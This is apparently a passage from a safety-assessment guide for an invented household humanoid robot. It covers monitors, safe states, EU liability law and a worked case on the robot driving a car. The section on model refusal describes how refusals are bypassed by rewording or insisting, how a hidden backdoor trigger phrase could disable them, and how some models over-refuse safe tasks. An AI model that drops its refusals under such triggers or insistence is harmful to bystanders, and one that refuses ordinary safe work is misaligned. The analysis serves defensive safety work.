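A second check can help if it makes different errors from the first. Suppose it filters out 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the correct ones. About 140 alarms would remain, and 65% of them would be correct. A temperature sensor would be a better second check on a camera than another camera, because steam or poor light could cause errors in both cameras at once.

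### Whether acting on an alarm helps

Stopping a robot can spoil a run that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved their simulated runs at regular intervals and tried different responses from the saved points, more than 128,000 times in all. One response was a short scripted recovery in which the robot pauses, puts down what it is holding if necessary, and backs away before trying again.

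Of 66 failed runs of the robot control model OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 contained a moment from which carrying on would probably have worked. Adding a scripted recovery as a second option raised the number to 34. But when the model's movements were deliberately made less accurate, the recovery sometimes did worse than carrying on.

They also compared the time saved by ending failed runs early with the time wasted on unnecessary restarts. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would waste more time than it saved if its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0% to 3.3%. In the two main tests, the data didn't show that any monitor was better than never intervening. A SAFE-style monitor did save time in some tests of a weaker model that failed more often.

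This calculation counts time but not injuries, and none of the simulated failures could hurt anyone. Preventing one scald by stopping Alder may be worth hundreds of unnecessary restarts. The result is still a useful warning about monitors on ordinary chores, because owners who lose time to a monitor will want to turn it off.

*MOON* shows a clearer benefit. On its first benchmark, acting on the monitor's alarms rescued about 164 runs that would have failed and caused about 68 that would have succeeded to fail. The monitor missed 43.7% of the failures.

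### Reaching a safe state

An alarm is useful only if the robot can do something safer than carrying on. A safe state is a condition of acceptable risk that the robot can enter after a fault or a breach of its limits. For an arm bolted to the floor, reaching a safe state often means cutting the power, because brakes then hold the joints in place.

A two-legged robot stays upright by making constant small corrections with its motors, so it falls if it loses power. If Alder were 1.5 metres tall and toppled like a stiff pole, its head would hit the floor at about 24 km/h. An emergency stop that cuts power could therefore be more dangerous to a toddler standing beside it than the fault that prompted the stop.

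Machine engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 stops it but leaves the power on. Category 1 usually suits a balancing robot best, because the robot can kneel or sit before the motors switch off. But kneeling requires a working battery, sensors and controller for a few seconds, and the fault that prompted the stop may be in one of them. The maker could add a reserve battery, a simple separate controller that only makes the robot kneel, and joints that resist movement even when the power is off, so the legs fold slowly. An assessor should ask which single faults would still make the robot fall.

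Kneeling with a pan of hot water in its hands would be dangerous too. Alder would first have to level the pan, find a clear surface out of a child's reach, put the pan down and step away. If no surface is within reach, standing still may be the best option, but only until the arm motors overheat. A robot driving a car has a similar problem, since the car may stop somewhere dangerous.

The danger may also come from something else in the room. Suppose Alder is heating soup when its battery runs low, so it walks to its charger and switches itself off. The robot is in a safe state, but the hob is still on. A safe state for a cooking task has to include the hob being off, so Alder would need enough battery in reserve to turn it off, or a separate switch that does so when the robot stops responding.

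The maker therefore has to define and test a safe state for each stage of each permitted task. If the maker can't do this for a task, it should leave that task off the list of permitted tasks. Stopping is usually easiest before a task begins, when the robot's hands are empty and it hasn't switched anything on. This is a strong reason to check requests against the list first and use monitors only for what goes wrong later.

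### Refusal by the model

A model can refuse a request if its maker has trained or instructed it to. This is the only automatic method that may catch a danger nobody listed, such as mixing bleach with ammonia.

But refusal depends on the same kind of judgement that may already have failed. The engineers in the Corolla trial got past refusals by rewording their instruction, and one model in Alt's tests became far more likely to act unsafely when the operator insisted. An owner at home can also reword an instruction or insist on it.

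Sinha and colleagues describe ways refusals could fail without the owner doing anything unusual. A VLA might inherit a hidden trigger from the language model it builds on. If the phrase "for testing only" often appeared in the training data next to instructions to suppress safety behaviour, including it in a request might switch off the refusals. Many robots also send their camera images to a remote computer, and an attacker who intercepted the images could remove a warning sign from them.

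The maker could use a second model to check the first one's decisions. Sinha and colleagues warn that the second model may need to understand safety across the robot's whole range of tasks. Two models can still be better than one if they make different mistakes, but the maker can't assume they will if both learned from similar data.

A robot that relies on its model to refuse jobs can also be less useful than one limited to a task list. The model may turn down safe jobs, as the two GPT models in Alt's tests often did, and the owner can't predict which ones. With a list, the owner can at least find out what the robot won't do before buying it.

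### Tesla's experience with warnings

Tesla's Autopilot has provided years of evidence about what happens when a maker states a limit but lets customers exceed it. Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to pay attention throughout. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering function was for motorways, but the software let drivers use it on other roads.

In 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers add safeguards to restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. The board investigates accidents but can't order changes. Tesla argued that such limits didn't apply to driver-assistance systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them.

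The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, later reviewed crashes involving Autopilot and concluded that foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently contributed to some fatal ones. Tesla disagreed with the regulator's analysis but issued a recall in December 2023. The recall was a software update that made alerts more prominent and added checks on drivers' attention, but it didn't confine the steering function to motorways. In 2024 the regulator began investigating whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars were still crashing.

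This is good evidence that warnings don't prevent all serious misuse. It doesn't show how many crashes a technical limit would have prevented, since nobody compared similar cars with and without one. A driver who couldn't switch on Autopilot might have paid more attention, or might have looked at a phone anyway.

The Benavides case raises the same question about a single crash. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技, relays a report on the case by the car site Electrek. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car passed a stop sign and a red light at about 100 km/h and hit a parked Chevrolet. It killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

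In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million to punish the company. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict, or at least reduce the $200 million.

Tesla was still fighting the verdict in November 2026. It argues that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side says that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

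Other groups have joined the dispute. A manufacturers' association says the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups add that the verdict could discourage innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

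A safety engineer would look beyond the driver's recklessness, because McGee's inattention and the lack of a technical limit could both have contributed to the crash. People often stop watching a machine that seems to be working well, and an owner who is supposed to supervise Alder from the next room will often do the same. If the maker can predict this, it has to reduce the risk in a way that works even when nobody is watching.

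### DJI's change from blocks to warnings

The Chinese drone maker DJI loosened its limits, the opposite of what the safety board had recommended to carmakers. For years its software had stopped drones from taking off or flying in certain restricted areas, such as those near major airports. In January 2025 it replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

DJI argued that the operator is responsible for flying legally and should make the final decision. It also pointed out that US rules didn't require the blocks, and that authorities had gained other ways to enforce the law, such as the identification signals that drones now broadcast. With the blocks in place, even a fire crew with permission to fly near an airport could lose time getting its drone unlocked.

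These arguments are reasonable for a trained pilot with permission to fly, but weaker for a new drone owner who dismisses the warning as a routine pop-up. DJI could have removed much of the delay by keeping the blocks but letting approved users unlock them faster.

To measure how the change affected safety, researchers would need the share of drone flights that entered restricted areas before and after January 2025. The number of sightings reported by airline pilots wouldn't be enough, because it also depends on how many drones are flying and how many people are looking for them.

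DJI's argument would be harder to make for a household robot. A drone pilot can see on a map where the restricted area begins, but Alder's owner usually can't tell whether a request is outside what the maker tested. An owner who reads the warning "this task is not approved" learns that it is, but not how likely Alder is to spill the water. If an owner holding a crying baby can dismiss the warning with one tap, the maker should expect many owners to do so.

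## Approving a new task and deciding who is responsible

Suppose Alder's owners keep asking it to drain pasta, and its maker decides to add carrying a pan of hot water to its approved tasks. The company has to work out how much of the old approval still applies and which homes should get the new skill first. If Alder later scalds somebody, a court may have to decide who pays, and its decision will depend partly on the records the company kept when it added the task.

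### A procedure for adding a task

The table sets out a workable procedure. Its numbers are invented, and a real maker should choose its own before testing begins.

| Step | Evidence to look at | What should trigger a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the change | Release plans, new attachments, outside skills and logs of refused requests | Open a file if any of these adds a task, or if 1% of households ask for the same unlisted task in a month |
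| Compare it with the approved use | The entries for the old and new tasks, side by side | Any value outside an approved limit sends the task to the next step |
| Decide whether it needs a new assessment | The hazard list and the existing safety case | A new hazard, a worse possible injury, a changed safeguard, or evidence that no longer applies |
| Test | Trials planned in advance, on the version the maker will release | More dangerous events than the plan allows means no release |
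| Release to a few machines | 3,000 runs in 50 homes | Expand only after the planned number of runs, and never early because things look good |
| Watch for incidents | Robot logs, owners' reports and repair records | One scald or seven spills pauses the release |
| Withdraw | The cause of the incident and the list of robots that have the skill | Switch the skill off everywhere unless the maker can show that the cause affects only some robots |

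A maker can easily miss the start of this procedure when owners begin asking for the pan, because there is no release to mark it as there is when engineers ship a new skill. Refused requests are often the earliest sign that owners may start using the robot for a new task, so they belong in the file even if the maker doesn't plan to support that task.

The comparison is quick if the maker has written proper entries. The pan of hot water breaks the dishwasher entry's limits on material, weight, temperature and distance. It also adds a new hazard and could cause a worse injury, so it needs a full assessment. If the maker only wanted to raise the maximum plate size from 30 cm to 32 cm, a short set of grip and balance tests would probably be enough. Whoever makes that decision shouldn't report to the team that has promised a release date.

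Releasing the skill to a few homes first limits the harm from dangers that the tests missed. Suppose Alder scalds someone in about one of every 2,000 runs, and the tests missed this because the test kitchens had no rugs. If 10,000 households get the skill on the same day and use it daily, Alder will scald about five people a day. That adds up to 35 people if the maker takes a week to notice and switch the skill off. If only 50 homes get it, the maker should expect one or two scalds in the first 60 days (3,000 runs). There is a 22% chance of seeing none, so the next stage should also be small. If that stage is 500 homes for a month, the chance of still seeing none is less than one in 1,000.

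The people in those 50 homes bear the risk for everyone else, so they should know this and agree to it. The maker might begin with homes that have no small children. That protects toddlers, but the maker then learns little about homes with toddlers, and lifting the restriction is another change that needs its own file.

The limit of seven spills assumes that the maker accepts one spill in 1,000 runs. At that rate, it should expect three spills in 3,000 runs, and seven or more would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. But if owners report only one spill in ten, seven spills will usually produce one report or none. Alder's wrist sensors can detect spills more reliably, because a pan that suddenly becomes 200 grams lighter on the way to the sink has almost certainly spilled.

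Withdrawing permission for a skill also takes preparation. A robot that has lost its internet connection won't receive the instruction to stop using a skill, so permission for a risky skill could expire every few days unless the maker renews it. The software should wait until Alder has put the pan down before disabling the skill.

### Three European laws and their dates

In the European Union, an assessor has to look at three laws. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), determines when a changed machine needs a new assessment. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), determines who compensates an injured person. The AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how that Act treats machinery.

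| Law | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027, with the older Machinery Directive in force until then |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI requirements for machinery | The European Commission has to add these to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
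| Product Liability Directive | Covers products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026 |

The last date was originally 9 December, which left products first sold that day under neither the old law nor the new one. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap by moving the date by a day. The directive works through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026, so an assessor should check the law of the country concerned.

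### When a change counts as a substantial modification

The European Union's Machinery Regulation calls a change to a machine a substantial modification only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone makes the change, physically or digitally, after the machine is on the market or in use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
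- It requires either a new guard or protective device that involves altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine, including a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the legal requirements). For most machines, the manufacturer does this assessment itself. An independent body must do it for a short list of products, including machines that use self-evolving machine-learning systems to perform a safety function.

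Suppose a software company sells Alder's owners a hot-water skill without the maker's involvement. The skill creates a scald hazard, and controlling it probably requires a temperature or tilt sensor that can stop the arm, so the change is likely to be a substantial modification. On a natural reading, leaving the sensor out wouldn't alter that, because the definition depends on what the change requires, not on what the seller fitted. A skill for watering houseplants might leave the floor slippery, but it would be hard to argue that it needs a new protective device. It probably wouldn't be a substantial modification, though a careful engineer would still assess it.

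Under the second condition, the maker's own update is not a substantial modification if it planned the hot-water skill all along. But a planned skill belongs in the original risk assessment, because the regulation counts digital changes that the manufacturer foresees as part of the machine's lifetime and requires protective measures to cover risks throughout the foreseeable lifetime. An assessor can ask to see where that assessment deals with hot water. If it doesn't, the maker either failed to assess a skill it had planned or hadn't planned the skill.

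A spoken request is not a modification because it changes neither the hardware nor the software. The rule therefore does not cover the easiest way to give a robot a new task. Other parts of the regulation are more relevant. They require designers to prevent abnormal use if it would create a risk, and they say the control system of an autonomous machine with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" must not make it "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space".

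That last requirement is close to a legal ban on task creep, but it is unclear which robots it covers. A maker could argue that a neural network that stopped learning before it left the factory is not self-evolving, even if it responds to requests that nobody tested. The rule also depends on how specifically the maker defines the task. Defining Alder's task as "household help" hardly limits it, so an assessor should insist on entries as specific as the one for the dishwasher.

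The regulation also requires records that are useful for the change procedure. A machine must identify its installed safety-related software, collect evidence of changes to its software, and keep a log of safety software versions for five years. Robots with self-evolving behaviour must also keep data on safety-related decisions for a year.

These rules may not cover home robots. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. However, a humanoid that folds laundry is less clearly a household appliance than a washing machine is. The maker should get a legal opinion before it designs its change procedure, because the test for a substantial modification may be different if the robot is excluded.

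If no product safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, the European Union's Product Liability Directive provides one for deciding who is liable. A change is then substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and changes the hazard or increases the risk. This test doesn't depend on whether the robot needs a new protective device, so adding the same skill could be a substantial modification for an appliance but not for a machine.

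### What the AI Act adds after the 2026 amendments

Under the AI Act, someone who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, technical documentation, and promotional materials and statements. Under a definition like this, the slogan "help with anything around the house" would be part of Alder's intended purpose. The Machinery Regulation, by contrast, defines intended use by the instructions alone.

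However, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The 2026 amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks. The amendments moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few articles apply to high-risk systems, and the article on changing a system's purpose isn't one of them.

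The European Commission instead has to write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The EU's amending regulation lists the parts of the AI Act that these requirements must reflect, including the main requirements for high-risk systems and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Monitoring and incident reports would support the last steps of the change procedure. The list leaves out the rule on changes of purpose, so a machinery robot given a new purpose may still be covered only by the narrower idea of substantial modification.

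The amendments were meant to remove overlaps between the two laws, and a maker will probably find one set of rules easier to follow. But the new requirements may not apply until August 2028, and until they do, a maker can't cite them as evidence that its AI is safe. If Alder turns out to be a household appliance and not machinery, the AI Act might apply more directly, which is another reason to settle that question early.

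### One scald with four possible causes

Suppose a household in the EU bought Alder in March 2027, and the robot later tilts a pan and scalds a visiting neighbour. To get compensation under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the neighbour has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

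A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider how the maker presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and whether it can learn or acquire new features after sale. The court would have to consider Alder's slogan, even if the manual excluded hot things.

The maker couldn't rely on that exclusion alone. According to the recitals in the text that the Council of the European Union published, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. Someone asking for help with a heavy pan while guests are waiting seems a good example of such misuse. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles, and they guide courts but don't bind them.

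If the maker added the skill through an update, the maker is the most likely to have to pay. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It loses that defence if the defect came from software under its control, and a product counts as under its control while it can supply updates. The maker could still argue that Alder was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Its file on the change would then be important evidence, because a court can order the maker to disclose it and can presume the product was defective if the maker refuses.

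If another company sold the skill, who is liable depends largely on whether Alder's maker consented to it. Under the Council of the European Union's text, a manufacturer doesn't consent just by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands, or failing to prohibit an add-on. Providing an open programming interface is therefore not enough, but the maker very likely does consent if it checks the skill and offers it in Alder's own app store. In that case the neighbour could claim the full amount from either company, and the one that paid could try to recover money from the other.

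If the maker had not consented to the skill, the neighbour's obvious claim would be against the company that sold it, since software is itself a product under the directive. The maker might still be liable if Alder had a defect of its own, such as a safety controller that let any outside program tilt a full pan over a person. If a hobbyist had shared the skill free of charge as open-source software, the directive wouldn't apply to the hobbyist, and the neighbour would have to show a defect in the robot or rely on other national law.

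If the owner taught Alder to carry the pan by guiding its arms, the owner doesn't become a manufacturer, because the European Union's Machinery Regulation exempts private users who modify their own machines for their own use. An owner who trained Alder for a catering business run from home might not be exempt. The Product Liability Directive doesn't affect national laws on carelessness, so a private owner could still be liable under those.

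The maker may remain liable here too, because it sold a robot that could learn. The Machinery Regulation prohibits changes to settings or rules, including during learning, that could lead to hazardous situations. If Alder's teaching mode let the owner exceed a safety limit, the neighbour could argue that the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement. The court would then presume a defect unless the maker proved otherwise.

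Compensation also depends on who was hurt. When a defect and a third party's actions both cause an injury, the maker still owes the injured person the full amount, so the owner's poor teaching wouldn't reduce the neighbour's compensation. If Alder had scalded the owner instead, a court could reduce or refuse compensation because of the owner's fault. An owner who had wrapped the handles in a towel to fool the temperature sensor would have a weak claim.

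The last possibility is that nobody added the skill. The owner said "help me with dinner", and Alder decided to drain the pasta. There is then no modifier to hold responsible. Under the Council of the European Union's text, which addresses this case fairly directly, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

The maker's best defence might be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the maker controlled the robot. Some countries may not allow that defence. It also looks weak here, because people have known for years that planning software can choose steps its users didn't have in mind. The maker would have to argue that nobody could have discovered this particular failure, even though draining a pan is an ordinary part of making dinner.

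The neighbour's harder problem would be finding out which of the four things happened, because the robot tipping the pan would have looked the same to her in each case. The records that the Machinery Regulation requires should help to distinguish between an update, an outside skill and a taught movement, but an improvised step may leave no readable trace. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect once she has shown that it is likely. The maker also can't avoid paying her by making owners responsible for new tasks in its terms of use.

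### The United States and China

In the United States, a maker generally doesn't need a safety regulator's approval before selling a consumer robot. The robot's radio has to meet Federal Communications Commission rules, but those cover things like interference, not the tasks the robot does. Shops and insurers may ask for a certificate from a testing laboratory.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission acts mainly after a product is sold. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard has to report it within 24 hours, and the commission can seek a recall. This system does not require the maker to submit a new skill for approval before an update. The maker therefore decides almost entirely on its own whether a skill involving hot water needs a fresh assessment, and the main outside pressure is the threat of recalls and lawsuits.

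Injury claims in the US depend mostly on state law. Many states reduce or exclude a maker's liability if someone altered the product after sale in a way the maker couldn't foresee, so a claim involving a skill that the owner taught the robot or bought elsewhere could end differently than it would in Europe. A jury can also divide responsibility, as one did between Tesla and the driver in the Benavides case.

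China requires a certificate, known as CCC, for products on an official list that includes many household appliances. A maker has to check whether the robot, or a part such as its power adapter, is on that list.

### What surgical robots can teach

Surgeons have for years used robots for operations outside their approved uses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a surgical robot for specific kinds of operations, but doctors may generally use it for others because the FDA regulates the sale of devices, not the practice of medicine.

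In February 2019 the FDA warned patients and doctors that some surgeons were using robots for mastectomy, the removal of a breast, although nobody had established that this was safe and effective. The FDA had not authorised any surgical robot for preventing or treating cancer. It was particularly concerned about long-term survival, because manufacturers' evidence for other operations had mostly covered complications in the first 30 days.

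The FDA described its evidence of harm as limited and preliminary. Part of it came from a randomised trial, published by Pedro Ramirez and colleagues in 2018, of 631 women with cervical cancer who had a radical hysterectomy, the removal of the womb and surrounding tissue. After four and a half years, 96.5% of those assigned to open surgery were alive and free of the disease, compared with 86% of those assigned to surgery through small cuts. Only about one in six of the operations through small cuts used a robot, so the trial was indirect evidence about robots. It also provided no evidence about mastectomy. Other researchers had found no significant difference in survival.

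The FDA was still right to warn people, because the missing evidence was about whether patients would survive. At the trial's rates, a surgeon who did 20 of these hysterectomies through small cuts would see about two more recurrences or deaths over several years than with open surgery. No surgeon could reliably notice that difference from their own patients, and each operation might have looked like a success, with small scars and a quick recovery.

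In August 2021 the FDA updated its warning, saying that the safety and effectiveness of robotic mastectomy were still not established. It had also heard allegations that researchers were running trials without legally required oversight, which suggests that its earlier warning had not kept all use within supervised studies. The agency wanted trials of the procedure to track outcomes such as cancer recurrence.

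A home robot can finish a new task smoothly many times, and its maker may still know little about harm that appears later. Alder's incident watch should therefore continue after the robot has finished some tasks. For instance, if the maker adds tidying a medicine cabinet, it should ask a month later whether anyone has taken the wrong tablets.

The comparison is limited in other ways. A surgeon controls the robot's movements throughout the operation, whereas Alder moves without a person controlling it. Surgeons have years of training, can lose their licence and work in hospitals that keep records, while Alder's owner may not have read the manual. A patient can also ask about the risks and refuse the operation, but the neighbour who came to dinner never agreed to the risk and may not have known that the robot was cooking.

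Doctors' freedom to use a product beyond its clearance also has a justification that rarely applies to household robots. A patient with a serious illness and no good approved treatment may have a strong reason to accept an untested one. People can drain pasta by hand, so a robot's maker loses little by keeping that skill switched off until the tests are finished.

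## Worked case: assessing a household robot asked to drive a car

The owner of Alder, the invented household robot, is expecting a large delivery and tells the robot to move the car. This could mean driving ten metres forwards on a private drive, from the garage door towards a closed gate, or driving out through the gate and along a public road. "Move the car off the drive" is a request for the second job, though the owner may well be thinking of the first.

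Neither job is in Alder's instructions, and the maker's engineer has already listed the request as foreseeable misuse. The maker can therefore block it, or write an entry for it and collect evidence. An assessor should refuse outright to approve driving on the public road. The driveway is a closer decision. Alder as sold should refuse that job too, but a maker could justify a very narrow approval if the car had a separate brake that didn't depend on the robot.

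### What driving adds to the hazards

Very little of the evidence for Alder's indoor chores applies to driving a car. The charger tests still hold, but the tests of how well Alder detects people don't, because they didn't include a windscreen, reflections or a child behind a parked van.

Driving most obviously adds speed and mass. At 3 km/h, slower than most people walk, a 1,500 kg car has about 520 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 120 times as much as Alder walking at 0.5 m/s. At 50 km/h, the car has nearly 280 times as much energy as at 3 km/h.

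But a car can still be dangerous at low speed. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) made reversing cameras compulsory in 2014, it estimated that reversing vehicles killed about 210 people and injured 15,000 a year. Nearly a third of those killed were under five.

Driving also puts different people at risk. Under Alder's dishwasher entry, children and animals stay out of the kitchen, but a street can't be cleared in the same way. A courier or a neighbour's child hasn't read the instructions and may assume that the figure behind the wheel has seen them.

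Alder may not have a good enough view to drive safely, because the car blocks part of it. Suppose a driver's eyes are 1.1 m above the ground, and the front edge of the bonnet is 0.9 m high and 2 m ahead of them. The line of sight over the bonnet drops 10 cm per metre, so the driver can see the head of a toddler 80 cm tall only if the child is more than 1 m in front of the car. If Alder's cameras are 10 cm lower than a person's eyes would be, that distance doubles to 2 m. To reverse, Alder would have to use the mirrors or read the reversing camera's screen through its own cameras.

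Alder would also control the car through hands and feet that can slip. A slip in the kitchen might break a plate, but a foot that slips off the brake may land on the accelerator. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes one way to steer without a firm grip. The team fixed two parallel wooden bars to a vehicle's steering wheel so that their remotely operated robot could turn it with an open gripper. This worked for a competition, but it required modifying the vehicle.

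UN Regulation No. 13-H, which covers passenger-car brakes, allows up to 500 newtons of force on the pedal in its main braking test. Most cars need much less, but 500 newtons is more than Alder's weight, so the robot would have to brace itself against the seat to push that hard. If its feet also had the 50-newton contact limit that might suit an open palm, Alder would stop pushing before many cars braked hard.

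### Half a second at the pedal

Alder's indoor speed limit would slow its braking too. *Task-specific Self-body Controller Acquisition by Musculoskeletal Humanoids* (2024) describes a humanoid that worked a car's accelerator with its ankle and updated the movement five times a second. At that rate, a robot could take up to 0.2 seconds to start responding to a new danger. If Alder's feet obey the same 0.5 m/s limit as its hands, moving a foot 15 cm from the accelerator to the brake would take another 0.3 seconds. The total delay would be up to half a second. A system built into the car would avoid most of it because it has no foot to move.

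A car travelling at speed v covers an extra distance v × t during a delay of t seconds. It then brakes at a steady rate a and stops after another v²/(2a). The table uses a = 6 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. The last column gives the delayed car's speed at the point where it would have stopped without the delay.

| Speed | Braking distance | Added by half a second | Total | Speed where a prompt car would have stopped |
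|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km/h | 0.06 m | 0.4 m | 0.5 m | 3 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 5.8 m | 4.2 m | 10.0 m | 25 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 16.1 m | 6.9 m | 23.0 m | 33 km/h |

At 30 km/h, a car that brakes at once stops just short of a child 5.8 m ahead, but a car that brakes after the delay hits the child at 25 km/h.

A human driver often takes a second or more to brake for something unexpected, so a robot with a total delay of 0.7 seconds could still react sooner. Alder's extra half second is a disadvantage mainly compared with automation built into the car. Delay would be a much bigger problem if Alder had to wait for a large planning model. In the Corolla trial, a single decision sometimes took ten seconds, and a car at 30 km/h travels 83 m in that time.

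### Why stopping the robot doesn't stop the car

If someone presses Alder's stop button on the drive, the robot may freeze with its foot on the accelerator. A car that starts at 3 km/h and accelerates at 2 m/s² covers five metres in under two seconds and reaches 16 km/h.

When Alder reaches a limit, it normally puts down what it is holding and steps back, which in a driving seat means letting go of the wheel. Cutting the robot's power may be no better, since a limp leg can still rest on a pedal. Even with no foot on the pedals, most automatic cars creep forwards in gear, and a car in neutral rolls on a slope.

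The safe state therefore has to include the car, which should be stationary, with its brakes on and its drive power off. Something other than Alder has to be able to bring that about. A suitable independent brake would:

- have its own controller and power supply, and share no parts with the robot
- release only while it receives a continuous signal from Alder and from a button in an adult's hand, so that a crash in the software, a dropped remote or a broken wire stops the car
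- cut the drive power as well as applying the brakes
- measure the speed and distance itself, and stop the car if either exceeds its limit
- hold the car in place afterwards, including on a slope

This would probably be enough on a gated drive, where stopping is nearly always the right response. On a public road, the same brake could leave the car stationary on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. To get the car to the roadside after Alder had failed, the backup would need to detect the road and steer. A device that could do that would itself be an automated driving system, so the owner would have little need for Alder to drive.

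### Ten metres on a private drive

The maker could write an entry for the drive in the same format as the one for the dishwasher. These values are invented too.

| Field | Limit | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One forward move of up to 10 m, ending in park | The independent brake measures the distance |
| Car | One automatic or electric model that the maker tested with Alder in the seat | The installer fits the brake to that car only |
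| Place | A dry, nearly level private drive with a closed gate and fixed wheel stops | The installer measures the slope, and the adult checks the gate and surface |
| People | Nobody in the car, and nobody inside the gate except the supervising adult | The adult walks round the car, and a contact strip covers the front bumper |
| Speed | 3 km/h | The independent brake |
| Supervision | A trained adult beside the drive, clear of the car's path, who holds down the button throughout | The brake stops the car when the adult lets go |
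| At a limit | The brake stops the car, and Alder keeps still until the adult releases it | The maker tests this from every limit |

At 3 km/h the move takes twelve seconds. If the adult needs a second to react, the car travels about 0.9 m before it stops. If the contact strip triggers the brake within a tenth of a second, the car stops in about 14 cm, so with a soft bumper 20 cm deep, the car could stop before its hard bodywork reached anyone. Makers of driverless factory trucks have long used bumpers like this.

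Tests of Alder's driving wouldn't be enough to justify the entry. Suppose 10,000 households each used the skill once a week, for a total of 520,000 uses a year. By the usual 3/n bound, 3,000 test moves without a dangerous event would still allow up to one such event per 1,000 moves, or 520 a year, any of which could kill a child.

The brake changes that figure considerably. Testing it with 3,000 stops, at a minute each, would take 50 hours. If those stops also produced no failure, the brake would fail no more than about once in 1,000 stops. If its failures were independent of Alder's, a dangerous move would then get past both about once every two years across the whole fleet.

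The assumption of independence is the weak point in that calculation. If Alder and the adult both fail to see a toddler crouching against the bumper, the brake gets no signal, however reliable it is. The contact strip is there for this case, and the maker would have to test it at every point along the bumper with something the size and softness of a small child. The test stops should also include a foot stuck on the accelerator, a wet surface and a nearly flat battery.

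Alder is sold without such a brake, so the verdict is to refuse. If the brake, the gate and the trained adult were all in place, a maker could defend an approval for one model of car on one surveyed driveway. The owner's request would still need to be checked to confirm that it meant this job, because the approval would not cover driving beyond the gate.

Few owners would gain much from having the robot move the car, since an adult has to stand beside the car the whole time. Some cars can already be moved from outside without a robot. UN Regulation No. 79, on steering, allows a driver standing within 6 m to move a car at parking speed with a remote control, and the car has to stop when the driver lets go of the button. An owner who can't get into the driving seat would probably do better to look for a car with that function before paying for a robot.

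Road traffic law generally covers roads and other places open to the public, so it often doesn't apply to a gated driveway, though this varies by country and US state. The robot still has to comply with product safety law, and product liability rules determine who compensates an injured visitor.

### Whether Alder could legally be the driver

On a public road, Alder has the same legal problem as NEO in the driveway, because vehicle law generally requires either a licensed person or an automated driving system assessed together with the vehicle.

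Alder might qualify as an automated driving system by function alone. FAME's *Automated driving system* (2024), an entry in a European glossary, describes such a system as hardware and software that can together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis in a specific operational design domain. This definition does not require the hardware to be fixed to the car. *J3016* (2018), an edition of the standard terms for driving automation, also treats the driving automation system as separate from the rest of the vehicle, though it notes that the two may share parts in practice.

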